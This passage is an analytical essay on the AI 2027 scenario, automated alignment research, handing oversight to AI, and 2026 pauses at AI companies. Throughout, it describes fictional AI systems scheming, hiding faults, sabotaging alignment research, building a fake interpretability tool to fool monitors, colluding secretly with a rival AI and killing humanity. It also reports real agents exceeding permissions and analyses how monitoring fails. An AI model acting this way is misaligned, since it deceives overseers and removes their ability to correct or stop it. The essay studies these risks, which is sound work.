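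The chance that a handover succeeds may also fall over time, since each new model is harder for the previous one to oversee. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with each handover, the chance that the first five all succeed is 32%.

The assumption that nobody can repair a failure makes an even bigger difference. Let p be the chance that the current generation is aligned, and r the chance that a misaligned generation is followed by an aligned one because somebody found the problem and fixed it. The chance that the next generation is aligned is then

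0.9 × p + r × (1 − p).

This gives 59% after five handovers if r is zero, 66% if r is 10%, and 84% if r is 50%. With r at 50%, the figure never falls below 83%, however many handovers follow.

A company therefore has good reason to work on finding and undoing mistakes, even if it can't make each handover much safer. But r probably falls as the AI takes over more of the work. Agent-3 mostly does what it is told, so people who understood its faults could still try to correct them, but Agent-4 hides its faults and is designing its successor. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation passes its misalignment on to a more capable one. Even honest AI researchers can produce misleading safety assessments, so a company can also miss failures that no one is hiding.

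### Keeping people involved

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a company can automate alignment research and still have people ready to repair mistakes. He wants companies to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike for an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who can solve the whole problem alone can also build the MVP and then finish much faster with its help.

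Carlsmith distinguishes the MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, people can check the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so their checking doesn't have to slow the research otherwise.

Carlsmith sees three main ways that automating alignment research could fail: people may be unable to evaluate the work, the AI may be scheming, or the company may not give the project enough time, computing power and staff. He is more hopeful about evaluation than Bowkis and colleagues. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, with experiments that can show a claim is wrong, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. They do worse with questions that only thinking can settle, such as those in philosophy. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research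 first and use it to test ways of evaluating the rest. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because the same problems hold back automation in other sciences and in capabilities research, but he warns that the solutions may arrive too late.

Scheming weakens this hope. A scheming AI could be excellent at capabilities research and deliberately poor at alignment research, so its success in one field would say little about the other. It could also withhold good ideas, which people would not notice even if they judged all the work they received correctly. Carlsmith considers three responses:

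- The AI systems that companies want to use may simply not scheme.
- Companies may learn to detect or prevent scheming.
- Companies may get useful research out of schemers safely, an option he finds "quite scary" because people would have to judge the work itself very well.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, for much the same reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible. Another commenter argued that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper lacks an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

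Carlsmith replied that if the AI isn't scheming, the problem is much like that of asking an AI for a better model design, so it should hold back capabilities research to a similar degree. The commenter roughly agreed. His reply answers the claim that alignment is uniquely hard to automate, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know whether a particular safety argument is complete.

Another commenter objected that a process that still needs people isn't really automated and can't quickly turn large amounts of computing power into research. Carlsmith answered that people who only look for problems needn't slow the work. He added that readers may treat his MVP as an AI ready for full hand-off, since he thinks this would change his analysis little. Such an MVP would be harder to build safely, because a company would have to trust it to make and carry out long-term plans.

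### When to hand over completely

An essay from Redwood Research, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, asks what would justify trusting AI agents to carry on without people. Its author combines four arguments:

1. The agents are approximately aligned and will stay that way until they finish the task.
2. They can't get around the automatic controls that remain in place.
3. Experience with supervised AI research shows that more of it would reduce the danger very little.
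4. The agents have incentives to behave as safely as people would.

OpenBrain could make few of these arguments. It can't show that Agent-3 is aligned, and it later puts Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, including the systems that are supposed to contain Agent-4.

The essay also suggests how AI systems might repair their own failures. A company could create many simulated copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Each would go wrong in a slightly different way, and the copies would notice and fix one another's faults. The author doesn't know whether this would work. The copies' faults would have to differ, since copies that share a fault won't notice it.

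The copies might also only be pretending to be aligned. One might plan to behave well for six months and then betray people when it gets to create its successor, which is close to what Agent-4 does. The author thinks researchers might detect such a thought, and that doing so is easier than preparing an AI for situations very unlike its training. OpenBrain's monitors do detect such thoughts, but they also raise false alarms, so the company is unsure what it has found.

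In February 2026, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gave a more general reason for handing work to AI systems. It argued that companies will find it increasingly costly to keep people in charge of every decision, and that nobody will be able to control a sufficiently capable AI against its will. Full deference would mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, handle other dangers and make strategic decisions. The essay recommends doing this with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Less capable systems are easier to check, but OpenBrain can't choose Agent-3 for that reason alone, because Agent-3 is a poor judge of alignment work.

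### Conitzer's objection

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls the full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms". People have to build the AI that does the research, and building it is their last piece of alignment work. If they then take no further part, the system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't, which is the case in the calculation above where people never repair a failure. He allows one exception, an AI that could simulate people faithfully and so keep consulting them, but nobody can build one today.

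Conitzer doubts that people could do this last piece well, because they don't know what to prepare for. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group tried to list the conditions under which companies could safely let AI systems design their own successors. The list included fixing computer security, understanding alignment deeply, and making sure that an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

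He thinks the suggestions varied so much because some people pictured a stronger version of today's AI and others pictured AI that runs its own factories. AI might also come to think in ways that people can't follow. People would then be unable to give it useful guidance because they wouldn't understand the choices.

Conitzer's objection is strongest against a company that removes people from the research. Carlsmith's plan keeps them as evaluators, and Conitzer agrees that some help from AI is a good idea. They disagree more about whether people can remain useful. Conitzer suspects that research will move too fast, or become too complex, for people to evaluate. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labeled the defendant high-risk. If judges already tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, he expects people to find it much harder to resist a superhuman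 AI's arguments. If companies are going to let AI improve itself anyway, he considers automated alignment research better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

### How much companies have handed over

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company might unknowingly use scheming AI systems to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. They acknowledged that outsiders knew little about AI use inside companies. Pistillo and colleagues had more evidence for Apollo's November 2026 report, which divides the handover into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions.

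AI does most of the routine research work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged by November 2026. Anthropic rates its research work on a six-level scale of automation, and in over 90% of that work, AI does at least large pieces under close human direction. AI "leads" a task when agents complete most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

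People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. The total must therefore be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most 0.0001%. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of internal coding agents reach human reviewers.

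These percentages don't show that review is failing, since most of the activity may be harmless. A company needs to know how many serious problems get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting faults in real records of agents' work, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the reviewers. They suggest testing reviewers the same way, as American airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-ray screens.

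Human reviewers can also be too slow. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Pistillo and colleagues also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's usual rate of 50 a week, people would need almost two years to review them, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

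Companies have handed over decisions the least. People still set the main research directions and approve important steps such as releasing a model. In one Anthropic project, though, AI agents designed every experiment, and people contributed meaningfully only by choosing the direction. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that Anthropic's 26% figure means companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions to deploy models. This overstates the figure, because people still approve the results of AI-led work.

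Companies publish these figures voluntarily and choose their own measures. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring most, but not all, internal uses of its models. Outside checks are also incomplete. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work, but this check was dropped partway through its assessment.

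Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never leave to AI, such as starting a large training run or deploying a new model internally. They also propose giving the people responsible for these decisions some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they reject. If they approve nearly all of the flawed proposals, the company has in practice left those decisions to AI.

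## The decision to race or slow down on unclear evidence

In the story, warning signs about Agent-4 appear in September 2027, when people at OpenBrain can still overrule their AI systems. But Agent-4 does most of the research, and DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using its best system because of a suspicion it can't prove.

### The arguments over Agent-4

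In its memo, the safety team cites these signs and OpenBrain's failure to correct models it had deliberately misaligned. The team argues that if Agent-4 were scheming, the company's methods would not reliably detect or remove the scheming. Other employees reply that the signs could be false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data center while Agent-3 checks its work. However, Agent-3 is much less capable than Agent-4, and Agent-4 guards the network.

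In AI 2027, the safety team wants OpenBrain to set Agent-4 aside until the team has finished testing it, without stopping all research. Agent-3 would design a more transparent successor, even if it were less capable. AI was speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25-fold in August and 50-fold with Agent-4, so going back to Agent-3 would roughly halve the pace. The company's leaders are interested, but they worry that China would take the lead if OpenBrain slowed down on its own.

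Then the *New York Times* publishes the leaked memo, along with test results on Agent-4's ability to help with bioweapons and persuade people. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House is also worried about job losses and how much power one company has gained. It rewrites OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. It considers replacing the CEO but backs off when employees protest.

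The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military attack, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

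In AI 2027, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment decide the vote. A summary on the AI 2027 website describes the evidence as "speculative but frightening" and notes that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if research slows.

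OpenBrain might not get even this much warning. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch Agent-4, which is already somewhat superhuman at AI research. In that case there would be no memo, and therefore no vote.

### What a two-month pause costs

At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes 50 months of human-pace algorithmic progress every month, so a complete two-month pause loses 100 months of progress, or a little over eight years. The same pause would have lost eight months of progress in March, when the multiplier was 4, and 20 months in June. Pausing loses more progress as AI improves, while the systems also become harder to check.

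Eight years is a high estimate for three reasons. Better methods account for only about half of normal AI progress, so the pause forgoes about four years of progress overall. OpenBrain is also approaching the limits of Agent-4's design, so there may be less than eight years of progress left to lose. The safety team's plan also keeps Agent-3 working. If Agent-3 continued capabilities research at 25 times the human pace, the two-month pause would forgo about four years of algorithmic progress instead of eight.

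In a race, how much a lab loses by slowing down also depends on how quickly its rival catches up. DeepCent is roughly where OpenBrain was two months earlier. If OpenBrain stopped and DeepCent accelerated just as OpenBrain had, DeepCent would catch up in two months. But DeepCent's multiplier in August is only 10. If OpenBrain's lead equals two months of work at a multiplier of 25, that is 50 months of human research, which would take DeepCent five months at its August pace. OpenBrain could therefore stop for about two to five months before losing its lead.

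The committee doesn't need proof that continuing would lead to an AI takeover to justify slowing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its members think continuing has a 20% chance of leading to a takeover and slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 50 percentage points. If these were the only considerations, they should continue only if they considered a Chinese victory at least 40% as bad as a takeover (0.2 ÷ 0.5).

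But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned in both endings, so China wouldn't necessarily be in control even if it won the race. That gives the two governments a reason to stop together, but it doesn't give OpenBrain a reason to stop alone, since a takeover by DeepCent's AI would be just as bad.

Slowing down would also help OpenBrain find out whether its suspicions are correct. In the slowdown ending, researchers prove only after the vote that Agent-4 lied to them. If the committee insists on proof before slowing down, it may never get any.

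### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain changes the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. OpenBrain has about 10 human alignment researchers with copies of Agent-3 to help them, against 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think 60 times as fast as people.

Agent-4 has its own alignment problem, which is how to make Agent-5 loyal to it. Most of the necessary research looks just like research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec, so Agent-4 can do it openly. When people ask about the suspicious parts, it claims the work is too complicated for them and gives confusing explanations. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

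OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 does most of this work because it is hard to justify paying more to run Agent-3 or Agent-4 than the smarter Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system, and it makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop. It even builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee members already believe that things are probably fine, and Agent-5 offers them profitable products and a decisive victory over China, so they give it more autonomy.

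By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favor negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he sides with them. In October, a two-month lead had seemed too short to risk. If the leaders see both that lead and the longer one as reasons to continue, no lead will make them stop.

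By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and people have probably lost their last plausible chance to stay in control. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots. Under a peace deal in 2029, they replace their AI systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish but serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. Throughout this period, people voluntarily give the AI systems nearly all of their power because the systems are useful and seem aligned. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

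### Pauses and pledges in 2026

AI companies faced smaller versions of this choice in 2026, and some of their decisions were consistent with racing. In February, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause from its safety policy. One of its slowdown pledges applied only if every rival slowed down too. Tech Trenches' skeptical *Same Song, New Ticker* argued in June that Anthropic would never have to keep that pledge, because some rival would always refuse.

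OpenAI, however, paused its most advanced training twice in three months after its agents took unauthorized actions, including breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the first pause, it also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* covered the second, in September. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI also shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

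OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research run within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitoring model can trigger it, and if Control Room itself fails, OpenAI's frontier research models stop working until it recovers. Control Room speeds up the response once a problem is recognized, but OpenBrain's managers disagree about whether they have a problem.

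OpenAI also had records of what its agents did, while OpenBrain has little more than hints about what Agent-4 is thinking. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company will stop after obvious misbehavior, at least for a few weeks, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that mostly behaves well and is only under suspicion.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is a closer comparison because no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress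 by January.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and that it was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which is the closest real-world equivalent to setting Agent-4 aside.

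At the multiplier of about 2.4 estimated earlier for Anthropic, stopping all research for six weeks would give up about 14 weeks of human-pace algorithmic progress. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, it would give up almost six years. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even so, six weeks is only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, though it is more of a shorter lead. OpenBrain would risk its whole lead by stopping for two months. Anthropic's decision therefore shows that a company may pause on incomplete evidence when it would lose fairly little by doing so.

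A company might still expect to lose more than this from a short pause. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research cite AI companies' expectation that an early advantage could become a lasting lead once models help build their successors. Companies also already depend heavily on their agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, so if the company stopped trusting them, it would have to give up a large part of its workforce.

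Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares. Tech Trenches believes some delay did occur, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

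Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the best evidence that a leading company won't always protect its position. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research, so the delay doesn't show what a company would do in OpenBrain's position.

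### The 14-day rule

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

The company can still use its older model during the wait, so the progress it gives up depends on how much faster the new one would make research. If Agent-4 works at 50 times the human pace and Agent-3 at 25, a 14-day wait loses 350 days of algorithmic progress, and a 90-day wait loses about six years. If a new model raised the multiplier only from 2.4 to 3, a 14-day wait would lose about eight days. A company would lose little progress by adopting the rule now, but the rule will be much harder to keep if AI research accelerates as it does in the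 story.

The rule also exempts alignment, security and other safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. The exemption would be a worse problem at OpenBrain, because Agent-4 sabotages alignment research in particular, which is what the safety team fears most. A rule that kept Agent-4 off capabilities research but left it on alignment research would allow that sabotage to continue.

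### Governments and rivals

Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps to slow AI development. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, recommended similar steps across the industry. The American government had also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

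Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenBrain's leaders make a similar argument about China. He also thinks safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which pushes other companies to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

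Governments in 2026 were therefore ahead of those in the story in some ways. In August 2027, the story's American diplomats are still considering what a treaty might look like, and OpenBrain gets its Oversight Committee only after a leak that October. But a hotline for incidents doesn't limit anyone's training. In the story, China stays close behind partly because it stole Agent-2, and Anthropic used part of its delay to make its models harder to steal.

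The president's refusal to negotiate is one of the more doubtful steps in the story, since China offers major concessions and most Americans want talks. In the story, he refuses because the Oversight Committee trusts Agent-5 and the US lead is growing. The team doesn't insist on this version. It compares predicting the strategy of such capable AI systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and invites readers to write their own branch from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

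If the closest competitors are American, Congress can make all of them wait at once, which no single company can do. Chinese developers would still be free to continue, but a 90-day wait would use up at most a quarter of a 12-month lead over them, or half of a six-month lead.

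## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

After the committee votes to slow down, but before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets its copies exchange thoughts directly. Half a million of them then have to write to one another in English on Slack. The copies must keep defending lies that Agent-4 told earlier, and they can no longer agree on new ones in private. Weaker models read all the messages, and the alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a better AI lie detector.

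OpenBrain also brings in several dozen leading alignment researchers from outside. This gives it five times the expertise of its original ten-person team, and the newcomers disagree with one another more than the old team did. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. Every copy claims the work is too complicated for people to understand, but the researchers know the field and keep asking, and the copies contradict one another.

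The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read a model's thoughts from its internal workings. It kept this secret so that it could use the method to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders now have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The AI Futures Project says in its notes that most people would have needed far less evidence.

### A slower model that people can read

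The enlarged team pursues dozens of ideas in parallel. It puts the most resources into Safer-1, a model that reasons in English, and avoids training the reasoning to look nice. By October, Agent-4 could speed up algorithmic progress 70-fold, but Safer-1 barely manages 20-fold. Safer-1 is also still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behavior as before. But people can read its reasoning, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting, and they can see how its goals differ from the Spec.

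In the main text, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models before it builds Safer-1. This fits poorly with a note in which the AI Futures Project adds that OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people working alone would be too slow. If the note is correct, Agent-4 helps train the first of the safer models just after researchers have caught it lying.

OpenBrain ends October with a weaker model than it had in September, while DeepCent keeps going. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders cooperate because they and much of their staff get positions in the merged project.

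The merger gives OpenBrain five times as much compute as DeepCent. This advantage matters more than it would have a few years earlier, because AI systems now do all the AI research in both countries and brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. The merger also ends the race among American companies. OpenBrain's American rivals start out three to nine months behind it, so the closest might have overtaken it during the slowdown.

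### What three months can buy

By January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable, aligned, and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The team trains many misaligned versions along the way. For each one, it compares the Spec with what the model thinks and then changes the training. One suggested change is to spend 40% of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

Whether three months are enough depends on the earlier condition A/a ≤ C/c, where A and C are the years of human work left on alignment and on a dangerous capability, and a and c are the speedups. OpenBrain's best model in January is no more capable than its best model in October, so c is effectively zero during the slowdown. What matters is whether the alignment work fits into the time available. In t years, the team does a × t years of work, so it needs

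a × t ≥ A.

Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast. If alignment research gets the full speedup, three months provide 20 × 0.25 = 5 years of work at the human pace. That is how much alignment needed in the earlier example, so the team would finish just in time. If alignment research goes only 4 times as fast, three months provide one year of work. The team would need 15 months, until January 2029, which is nine months after OpenBrain builds a superintelligence.

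Even three months is a generous count, since it starts at the vote. Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December, and most of the work on Safer-2 takes about a month. That month provides 20 months of human-pace work at the full multiplier, or four at the lower one. The enlarged team should achieve more in each of those months than the original ten people would, but a team five times as large is five times as fast only if its members can divide the work perfectly.

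The *AI 2027* team writes that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this alone. The ending therefore needs a speedup much closer to 20 than to 4. If half of the alignment work still went only twice as fast, as in the earlier example, Safer-1 would make the work as a whole only 3.6 times as fast.

The best argument for a higher figure is that readable reasoning makes alignment easier to measure. Researchers can change the training and read the model's reasoning to see whether the change helped, which removes part of the reason alignment research lagged.

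Researchers who try many training methods and keep the one that produces the best-looking written reasoning may end up with a model whose reasoning only looks good. Safer-1's designers avoid rewarding good-looking reasoning directly, but choosing among methods this way has a similar but weaker effect. The ending assumes that the written reasoning stays honest.

### How the lag returns

| Model | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Alignment | Who can follow its reasoning |
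|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | Misaligned | People |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70, like Agent-4 in October | Aligned | People |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Researchers accept the safety case | Safer-2, but not people |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Aligned, but people can't confirm it | Earlier AI systems at best |

Safer-3 has an advanced design similar to Agent-4's, so people can no longer read its thoughts. Safer-2 can, and OpenBrain plans to keep using each model to oversee a more capable one. OpenBrain starts from a sounder position than it did with Agent-3, because people could check the first aligned model themselves. But from Safer-3 on, they depend on what one AI reports about another.

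They also have very little time to check those reports. At a multiplier of 200, OpenBrain makes almost four years of algorithmic progress every week. If alignment still needed a relative speedup of 1.67, as in the earlier example, alignment research would have to go 333 times as fast as people could do it. It could not go that fast if a substantial part of the work had to wait for a person.

By April, almost half a million superhuman AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed. They have written most of the tests for Safer-4 and most of its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to use. The case seems sound, but the human researchers disagree about whether the AI systems are aligned. The humans could have missed something, or made a mistake with an earlier model that later ones inherited. They know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is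 too late. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Soon AI systems are tutoring the technical staff, who still fall further and further behind the research.

The chance of repairing a failure made the biggest difference in the earlier calculation about repeated handovers. OpenBrain repairs many failures on the way to Safer-2, but by Safer-4 its chance of repairing one is close to zero.

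OpenBrain had a chance to go more slowly. In February, Safer-3 describes three strategies to the president: hold back and let China win, race for an overwhelming lead, or make a deal. According to the AI Futures Project, Safer-3 also thinks that unknown problems might cause people to lose control of its successors, and that it could reduce this risk if it had more freedom to be cautious. The president chooses to race. OpenBrain has far more compute than DeepCent, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. DeepCent is still close, with a multiplier of 150, but OpenBrain's lead is growing. The refusal in April therefore looks more like a choice than the people making it admit.

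### The deal with China

Chinese officials suspect that their own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4. They can't risk slowing down, so they adopt a quick method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. The successor model, DeepCent-2, gains their trust and a role in the military. In June 2028, American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. China has older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has long been in charge of data center security, but the talks go no further.

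In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two superintelligences agree to divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners. Because neither trusts the other, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement, along with chips that can run nothing else. DeepCent-2 describes the agreement to the Chinese government as an ordinary peace treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. Both governments sign the treaty and begin replacing their chips.

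The American officials can't check what Safer-4 tells them, because DeepCent-2 confesses in a form that only another superintelligence would recognize. In the race ending, the superintelligences of both countries also design a Consensus-1, and the public celebrates peace and growing wealth. People living through 2029 would have trouble telling which ending they were in. The endings differ because Safer-4 is aligned and Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4, and by then nobody outside the AI systems can test for that difference.

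### How much luck the ending needs

*AI 2027* doesn't defend its slowdown ending as a plan. It says the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describes how people might "successfully muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and good people winning power struggles. When the host of AXRP asked Lifland whether humanity gets luckier than it should in several places, he agreed, adding that every author would accept that the people in the story could not be very confident of success. In *First look* (2026), Larsen told Axios that the team instead recommends spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so".

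Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is harsher. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors didn't mean the slowdown ending to be realistic, but guesses that he thinks it even less likely than they do. He calls it "an exercise in hope" and considers it worth doing as long as readers recognize it as one.

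Almost any version of this ending would need OpenBrain to be able to stop its most dangerous model, build a readable one that is strong enough to compete, and align it within months. These requirements are more serious problems than an implausible merger or election, which doesn't by itself show that a good outcome is implausible. Every detailed story contains unlikely details, and a different arrangement might have protected OpenBrain's lead just as well.

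The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* questions Agent-4's cooperation in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 mostly sticks to its assigned tasks once people are watching it, and then lets OpenBrain shut it down. This is one of the more convenient events in the story, since Agent-4 guards OpenBrain's network. The project considers it plausible that a model this capable and this misaligned would not "go down without a fight", and wrote this second scenario partly to explore what might happen if it resisted.

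The LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, written around October 2025, disputes the second step. It argues that models reasoning in words probably can't become superhuman coders, let alone researchers. The post assumes that a superhuman coder needs an 80% time horizon of at least a month (160 working hours), which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 800 hours. If training a model to reason can multiply its horizon by at most 20, the underlying model needs a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Based on past models, the post estimates that this would take about 6.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training, while the available text is enough for only about 2 × 10²⁷.

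These estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. The post's 95% interval for the necessary training runs from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³² FLOP, so the lower end is within reach even on the post's own assumptions. The text limit also leaves out data that AI systems generate for training, which OpenBrain uses heavily. Lifland and his colleagues now doubt that anyone knows which horizon a superhuman coder would need. But the post is right that if the first AI that can automate research doesn't think in readable words, OpenBrain would have to invent a new kind of model for Safer-1 in the middle of the crisis.

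In the story, giving up unreadable thoughts sets OpenBrain back only about three months, because Safer-2, which is still readable, matches October's Agent-4 by January. If the readable model had instead reached a multiplier of only 5, and alignment research had received the full benefit, three months of work would have produced 15 months of progress at the human pace rather than five years.

### The case that alignment is easier

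Other critics think that the third step, aligning a model within months, is less of a miracle than it seems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay that doesn't discuss this ending, argues that an AI about as capable as people doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly. It has to build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and that successor can do the same. At first, each could use the method that people used, training the next model on hard tasks that involve following instructions and relying on the good behavior to carry over to new situations. If that failed, an AI might invent better tools for looking inside its successor. It might also understand the successor more easily than people could, because the two might think in the same "language".

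The last suggestion conflicts with the earlier part of the story, where Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's thoughts. In the slowdown ending, Safer-2 can follow Safer-3's thoughts, and the chain of models works much as the essay suggests. Nobody has run the experiment that would show which case is right, since it requires models that no longer think in words. Small steps also help only if each model is aligned to begin with, and Agent-3 was not aligned.

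This argument is about the size of A. If aligning Safer-2 needed only six months of human work, a fourfold speedup would finish it in six weeks, and OpenBrain could stop completely without losing its two-month lead. If it needed 20 years, the work would take a year even with the full multiplier of 20. People who agree about the rest of the plot could therefore reasonably see the slowdown ending as either cautious or hopeless, depending on which case they expect.

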